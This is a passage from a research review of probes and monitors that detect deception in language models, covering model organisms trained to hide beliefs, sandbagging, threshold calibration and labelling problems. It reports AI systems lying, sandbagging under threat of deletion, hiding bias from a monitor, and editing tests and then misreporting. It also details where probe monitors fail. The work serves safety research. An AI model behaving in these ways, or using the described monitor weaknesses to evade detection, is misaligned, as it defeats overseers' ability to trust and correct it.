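The last row shows that one random direction in 40 scores at least 0.926 on the whole dataset, so the instruction-pair probe's 0.936 is very weak evidence that it detects lies. On identical replies, the probe's AUROC is lower but exceeds the random directions' scores by more. The probe therefore seems to capture some information about whether the denial is false, even though none of its training examples contained a lie.

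The lies and honest denials still answer different questions, so a probe could separate them by topic. The knowledge direction's performance also varied by model. On identical replies, it clearly beat random directions on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly beat them on Qwen, but it did not beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

### Lies in the model's own words

Kirch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, studied probes trained on text that the model did not generate itself. According to Al Zami and colleagues' summary, these probes generalise worse. Of the eight behaviours Kirch and colleagues examined, deception had the largest fall in AUROC when the domain of the data changed.

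Al Zami and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much on-policy data can help. They trained one probe on instruction pairs and another on 3,285 of Llama's own replies, 1,634 of them lies. The second probe's mean AUROC on Llama's five benchmark datasets was about 0.878, which was 0.100 higher than the first's. But the instruction pairs contain only true statements, so the gain could also come from training on actual lies.

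Probes trained on scripted data can also work well on some on-policy lies. The instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.971 on a separate set of 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers that Llama produced under other system prompts.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-policy data would solve the transfer problem. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open-weight models in 12 settings that give a model a reason to lie. In one, a chess-playing model has to stay below a certain rating or face deletion, and it picks a worse move than it otherwise would. In another, a star marks the correct answer in each of several examples. The model then follows a star to a wrong answer and gives a justification that never mentions the star.

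To label the replies, they first asked the model each question neutrally and recorded the answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure. If the two answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with all the available information. This review changed about 25% of the labels.

The detectors were Gemma 3 models rather than activation probes. They were fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types, but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training for longer or combining more datasets did not close the gap.

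On-policy training data was therefore not enough to make these detectors generalize. Hopkins and colleagues did not train matching detectors on off-policy text, so their results don't contradict the finding that such text does additional harm. Fine-tuning can change a model's internal features, so a linear probe trained on the same data might behave differently.

Detectors trained on one set of false claims of inability, about ASCII text, transferred well to sandbagging at chess, but those trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lies did, as expected if the detectors relied on spurious features. But they also suggest that some of the supposed lies were not lies. A model that follows the star may not represent the star as the cause of its answer, in which case its false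 explanation hides nothing a detector could find.

### Models trained to lie

Lies that a model tells in response to a prompt may differ from lies it learned during training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared the two in *Did you lie?* For prompted lies, they gave 31 open-weight models trivia questions under 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. For trained lies, they made 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have an undesirable trait so that researchers can study it.

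One organism believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine form. When asked the user's gender, it reasons that it knows, then says that it has no such information. Cooney and colleagues kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected answers to new kinds of questions, and it did in 60% of cases for the gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% for those built on Qwen 3.6 27B.

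Earlier model organisms may not have held the beliefs they denied. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence of belief in most of them. The Liars' Bench model that should believe its user is male assumed this in only 49% of the new cases, so scores on the gender-secret dataset may be poor partly because the model isn't lying.

They retrained every detector on each organism. The table gives median scores.

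| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

A judge model that read the organisms' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

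Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt instead of through fine-tuning. The instruction-pair probe still did badly, with an AUROC of 0.68, so fine-tuning was not the main cause of its failure. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.90–0.93, which suggests that fine-tuning caused most of its drop on the fine-tuned model.

The prompts may explain the instruction-pair probe's result. In the trivia data, lies follow prompts that encourage lying and honest answers follow prompts that encourage honesty, so a probe can do well by detecting the prompt. In the gender experiment, the same system prompt precedes both false denials about gender and honest answers about other topics, such as the user's age. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.68 when the prompt no longer predicted the label. The kind of lie also changed, so the prompt may not explain the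 whole drop.

The same confounder complicates the results on model scale. On prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a capability index. More capable models may have clearer representations of their own dishonesty, or just of the instruction. Cooney and colleagues did not test whether the trend holds for trained lies.

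The more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues helped on some models and hurt on others. The median balanced accuracy was 0.81 with these pairs, compared with 0.84 with the original pairs.

### Differences in definitions, labels and metrics

Kretschmar and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model holds the opposite belief in some neutral context. Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold that belief while making the statement. The definitions diverge when a prompt changes what the model represents as true. For example, when a model playing a company spokesperson repeats the company's position, it may be lying under the first definition but sincere under the second. No probe could satisfy both definitions in such cases.

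Some labels may simply be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the official answers to the harm-pressure choice questions on Llama. It disagreed with 34% of those behind replies labelled as lies. If all of those replies were honest, a perfect lie detector would tie on them and have an AUROC of only

0.66 + ½ × 0.34 = 0.83

This calculation is pessimistic because the checking model makes mistakes and a reply can contradict the model's belief even if the official answer is wrong. But it suggests that scores near chance on this dataset are weaker evidence against probes than they look.

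The choice of metric also makes a large difference. On trained lies, the instruction-pair probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which is close to chance, but an AUROC of 0.75, which indicates a fair amount of signal. If its scores for lies and for honest answers were normally distributed with equal variance, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using answers to ordinary instructions, and it evidently did not work well for the model organisms.

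A confounder can cause this kind of error. In the two-coordinate example, the difference-of-means probe outputs y + 3.6s. If the confounder is absent from every reply in the target data, deceptive replies score −2.6 and honest ones −4.6. The AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of zero the probe flags nothing. Removing the confounder would make the zero threshold separate deceptive replies from honest ones without changing the AUROC, so a study that reported only AUROC would not show the benefit.

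When the comparison is limited to AUROC, the results agree better than the papers' conclusions suggest.

| Study | Detector | Familiar or prompted lies | Other or trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Zami and colleagues | linear probe, Llama | 0.983 | 0.732 |
| Goyal and colleagues | small neural network | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | fine-tuned model | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Cooney and colleagues | instruction-pair probe | 0.91 | 0.75 |

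### Whether different lies share a direction

A probe that works on several kinds of lies doesn't necessarily use a direction that they share. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general truth direction could be a superposition, or sum, of directions that are each specific to one kind. A simple calculation shows how this would work. Suppose that k kinds of lies each shift the activations by the same distance along their own direction, that these directions are perpendicular, and that the noise is equal in all of them. If a dedicated probe for each kind has an AUROC of A, a probe along the sum of the directions has an AUROC on every kind of

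Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √k)

With A = 0.98 and four kinds of lies, this is 0.85. The probe would look fairly general, but it would score 0.5 on a fifth kind whose direction is perpendicular to the other four. Training on all but one kind and testing on the one left out is therefore a much better test of a shared direction than training and testing on all of them.

Al Zami and colleagues ran this test on Llama. Probes trained on all but one dataset averaged 0.850 on the one left out, or 0.915 excluding false denials of knowledge. This is hard to explain if each kind of lie has a completely separate direction, so most of these lies appear to have something in common.

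The datasets may share a feature other than deception. When the researchers excluded false denials, a direction computed from sycophantic and non-sycophantic personas, with no deceptive role among them, averaged 0.936, higher than the 0.917 of a direction built from deceptive personas. The shared feature could be broad, such as saying what suits the situation instead of what is true, or it could be a confounder that recurs across the datasets.

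The result also depends on the model. On Qwen, the direction from deceptive personas scored 0.453 when transferred, below the 0.559 of ordinary probes. Getting Qwen to play the personas more convincingly barely helped. Ying and colleagues found that post-training reorganises how a model represents truth and separates sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods. Differences in post-training could therefore affect how much a model's lies have in common.

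These possibilities limit what removal can achieve. Suppose a method removes every confounder and leaves a probe that uses only the direction d, which represents the lies in its training data. If another kind of lie shifts the activations by t, the average difference in score between lies and honest replies is d·t. This is zero when d and t are perpendicular, so removal could raise an inverted probe to about 0.5 but no higher. A developer could test for this case by training a second probe on the target lies. If that probe does well but removal raises the original only to about 0.5, the two kinds of lies probably share no direction, though a confounder that nobody has removed could produce the same result.

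Removing spurious features seems most promising for the failures of instruction-trained probes, because these probes' scores fall when the prompt no longer predicts the label. False denials of knowledge look harder to address. Detecting them seems to require information about what the model knows, and the direction that carries this information does not reliably detect other lies. On Gemma, this knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.277 on instructed deception. Adding it to the persona direction improved transfer on Mistral and Qwen, made no clear difference on Llama and reduced transfer on Gemma by 0.061. *Beyond Liars' Bench* proposes training separate probes for different contexts and another component to choose between them. That component would also have to recognise new contexts correctly, and could learn spurious features of its own.

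## Using a deception probe as a monitor

Besides a high AUROC, a monitor needs a threshold that keeps false alarms rare and still works when the traffic changes.

### False alarms when deception is rare

Suppose that a model writes a million replies, of which 100 are deceptive, and that a probe catches 95% of the deceptive ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms

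0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms

so under 1% of the alarms are real. In general, if a share π of replies is deceptive, t is the share of deception caught and f is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In this example, catching every deceptive reply would add only five true alarms, but halving the false-positive rate would almost double the share of alarms that are true.

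A probe can have a high AUROC even if most of its alarms are false. The probe in the example has an AUROC of 0.9975 if the scores of honest and deceptive replies are normally distributed with equal variance. A stricter threshold could make half of its alarms real, but the probe would then catch only about 54 of the 100 deceptive replies. Its false-positive rate would be about 1 in 19,000. If a probe flags none of n honest replies, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n, so the developer would need to test roughly 56,000 honest replies without a false alarm to confirm that the rate is that low.

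Spurious features can cause a large share of the false alarms. Suppose that 2% of the honest replies are harmless role-play and the probe flags 40% of those. These flagged replies would make up about 8,000 of the 9,999 false alarms. If the developer removed the role-play feature and the probe still caught as much deception, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 0.9% to 4.5%. There would still be about 21 false alarms for every real one.

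It therefore makes sense to use the probe as a first filter and have a slower check, such as a judge model, review its alarms. If the judge confirms 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real and 100 false alarms remain, and the judge processes only 1% of the replies. This calculation assumes the judge's errors are unrelated to the probe's. A judge that also misclassifies role-play as deception would confirm many more of the false alarms.

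### Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

A probe's detection rate can depend heavily on how its threshold is calculated. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the instruction-pair probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they could reproduce its detection rate of 95–99% at 1% false positives only by following the released code, which appears to differ from the described method. The described method averages the token scores in each ordinary reply and sets a threshold that 1% of these averages exceed. The code instead pools the tokens from all the ordinary replies and uses the 99th percentile of their individual scores. With the threshold set as described, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

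Pooling tokens can make a threshold too low. Suppose 980 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and another 20 have 10 tokens each, all scoring 5. The short replies contain only 0.1% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 0. A threshold just above 0 flags all 20 short replies, which is 2% of replies instead of the intended 1%. Isolated high-scoring tokens in long replies would have the opposite effect and make the threshold too high.

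The threshold can also stop working when the developer updates the model. Suppose further training moves every activation by the same vector δ. Every score then changes by w·δ, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes how many replies exceed the threshold. In the example with normally distributed scores, an upward shift of half a standard deviation raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, or about 34,000 false alarms. A downward shift of the same size lowers the detection rate from 95% to 87%.

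Correcting a shift like this is fairly easy because it doesn't require examples of deception. The developer can score recent traffic and choose a new threshold that 1% of replies exceed. A few deceptive replies among a million barely affect the threshold. But recalibration restores only the false-positive rate. If the update has changed how the model represents deception, the developer has to train a new probe, and even that may not be enough, as Cooney and colleagues found with models trained to lie. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable.

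### Averaging over different tokens

The choice of tokens over which to average activations can change a result as much as the choice of probe. In five small models, the role-play probes that gave inverted scores on sandbagging data averaged activations over the whole reply.

A 2026 follow-up experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tested how much the inversion depended on this averaging. It compared two logistic regression probes trained on the same 287 role-play replies. One averaged activations over the full reply and the other over its last four tokens. The experimenter tested each probe on 912 sandbagging replies, and again after replacing each reply with "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the original choice.

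| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original replies | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the original replies, switching to the last four tokens raised the AUROC from well below chance to slightly above it. The fixed sentence then helped one probe and hurt the other. These two effects differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The experimenter chose this comparison and the four-token window before running the follow-up on this model. A later correction to how the code split some training replies changed the difference only to 0.395.

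The experiment does not show that formatting caused the original inversion, because the fixed sentence removes the model's reasoning as well as the formatting. Much of the evidence that a reply was sandbagging may have been in that reasoning. In earlier tests, removing only the formatting tags from the sandbagging replies did not help. With the fixed sentence, both probes still had AUROCs below 0.5, so neither choice of tokens produced a usable monitor.

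The test data also contain a strong confounder. The questions come from two sources, and a score based only on the source has an AUROC of 0.946. Only 50 of the 912 examples break the correlation between source and label. The opposite effects of the fixed sentence appeared within each source separately, but with so few exceptions, it is hard to know how much the probes relied on the source. A developer who reports only a probe's layer and AUROC leaves out information needed to interpret the AUROC.

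### Long inputs and probes in production

Averaging has another disadvantage when texts are long. If only 100 tokens in a text of 900,000 are relevant, they have one part in 9,000 of the weight in the average score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind encountered this problem while developing probes for Gemini models. Their work informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not deception by the model, and are applied to the user's input instead of the model's reply.

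Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution but, as with max-pooled latents, makes false alarms more likely on long texts. A compromise is to average over a short window and take the highest window average anywhere in the text. For a window of ten tokens ending at token t, the score is

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, summed over j = t − 9, …, t

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is a learned weight, as in the attention probe that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. The probe's output is the largest v̄ₜ. One stray token then has less influence, while ten suspicious tokens in a row can still raise an alarm.

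Kramár and colleagues compared these designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes only on short inputs, except in the fifth row. The long inputs were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Harmless short inputs flagged | Harmless long inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
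| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The averaged linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long input, although it did reasonably well on short ones. The ten-token window solved most of this problem without long training examples. Training on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

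A deception monitor could have the same problem with agents, because a single false sentence may appear in a very long record of work. The window might help less with omissions, since the deception may not show in any particular group of tokens.

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The false-positive rate on ordinary inputs had a weight of 50, and the rate of missed attacks had a weight of 5. If 100 inputs in a million are attacks, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. They deliberately made the test data different from the validation data. For example, the ordinary validation inputs had nothing to do with coding, while the short harmless test inputs were all coding requests. This gives a more realistic estimate of how a fixed threshold performs on new traffic.

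The training set also included "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a past data breach. They serve the same purpose as honest replies that contain a confounder in deception data. The ten-token-window probe still flagged 6.71% of the short hard negatives in the test set, about ten times its rate on ordinary short inputs. It also missed 42.46% of attacks that Gemini rewrote as part of a story, so varied training data and a better design did not make it robust to every change in wording.

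Kramár and colleagues then combined a probe with a judge model. The probe alone classifies inputs that score below a low threshold or above a high one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. When the judge handled 8% of inputs, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide. It also costs a small fraction of what running the judge on every input would cost. Its success on cyberattacks doesn't guarantee that it would work for deception, because experts can label a request as an attack by reading it, but nobody can reliably label a reply as strategic deception that way.

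### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues argue that the lack of trustworthy examples is the main obstacle to progress on deception detection. Whether a reply is strategic deception depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which we can't observe directly.

It can be difficult to distinguish a strategy from a reflex. A dog may whine at the door because it wants its owner to think it needs the toilet, or only because whining has led to playing in the garden before. One could test this by checking whether the dog behaves differently when its owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically.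 It might have planned to hide its bias from the monitor or just acquired a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries alone are not enough to tell which.

Role-play creates a second ambiguity. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether prompts from the MASK benchmark looked like ones they would see in deployment. Most of the models rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. In one MASK scenario, it played a secret service agent lying to the President and added stage directions about its posture and gaze. The benchmark labels this reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. Asking about plausibility can make a model suspicious, so the survey does not prove that the models treated the scenarios as fictional while answering them.

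A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest error, but a researcher who compared it with Gemini's usual answer would label it a lie.

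Mislabelled examples make it difficult to judge whether someone has removed the right feature. Suppose that a test set has 100 replies labelled deceptive, but only 60 are strategic deception and the other 40 are harmless role-play. None of the 100 honest replies involves role-play. A probe that detects both deception and role-play has an AUROC of 1 on this set. If a developer removes the role-play feature perfectly, the 40 role-play replies score the same as the honest ones, and the AUROC falls to

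0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.8

Although the removal worked, the test suggests that it damaged the probe, so a developer who trusted these labels would put the spurious feature back. The labels can also hide a remaining confounder. If every available example of deception comes from a prompt or from deliberate training, testing on those examples cannot show whether a probe would detect deception that arose another way.

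Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels. At first they labelled a model sycophantic if it changed its answer to match the user's opinion, but many of these changes turned out to be random variation. When they compared GPT-5's judgements with a human annotator's, the two agreed on all ten sycophancy examples, eight of the ten factual lies and six of the ten examples from games. With so few examples, these are only rough estimates of how often the two agree.

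Research on human deception has a similar problem. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis, estimates that studies without verifiable labels report accuracies about 5.7 percentage points higher than studies with clear, verifiable labels. It suggests that telling participants to lie or tell the truth may make liars and truth-tellers easier to distinguish than they are in real life. Instructing a model to deceive could make a probe look better for the same reason.

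### Possible ways around the labelling problem

The most popular alternative is to detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intentions. One lie-detection researcher who recommends the critique by Smith and colleagues is still optimistic about this approach. He argues that experiments can establish whether a model believes many factual statements, and that knowing when it says something it believes is false would be valuable. Smith and colleagues agree that such lies are easier to elicit, but they think the same ambiguities remain in a weaker form. A model may give a false answer by reflex or in character, or because the prompt has changed its belief.

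Some people question whether role-play is a useful exception. A language model can simulate many characters, and its usual assistant persona may just be the most likely one. On this view, safety depends on whether the model would drop the role if the stakes became real, which is hard to test without creating a dangerous situation. A developer who accepts this argument would want the monitor to flag deceptive role-play, so the role-play feature would no longer be spurious.

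Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is in little doubt. But Smith and colleagues point out that this makes written intent a confounder. Every example labelled deceptive contains it, and deception that the model does not write about is labelled honest. A probe could learn to detect the written plan and miss deception without one, and the test data would not reveal the failure.

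Fine-tuning a model to have a known belief and hide it does not fully avoid the problem, because researchers still have to show that the model has the belief. Cooney and colleagues call this circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that some method can detect. These lies may be easier to detect than the ones that matter most. A capable model might also recognise the evaluation and lie less subtly there than in deployment.

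Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. For instance, an agent might edit a test so that its code passes and then report that it fixed the code. Even in such a case, the behaviour could be a reflex learned in training. They suggest developers could specify such behaviours and build detectors for them without determining whether each case is strategic.

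How much the labelling problem matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that detectors can be one of several auditing tools, from a "strong hope", that they can support confident claims about a model's beliefs. A probe that responds to general misbehaviour may be good enough for the weak hope if it often leads investigators to real problems. They can follow up an alarm by reading the transcript or checking the agent's files, and each confirmed case provides a new labelled example.

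The strong hope would require something like evidence that a model is at least 95% likely not to have a particular hidden goal. For the absence of an alarm to count as evidence, the developer needs to know how often the probe misses the relevant kind of deception, and can't measure that rate without trusted examples. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods. Their best single-layer probe on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models they tested, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 after extensive tuning, even on prompted lies.
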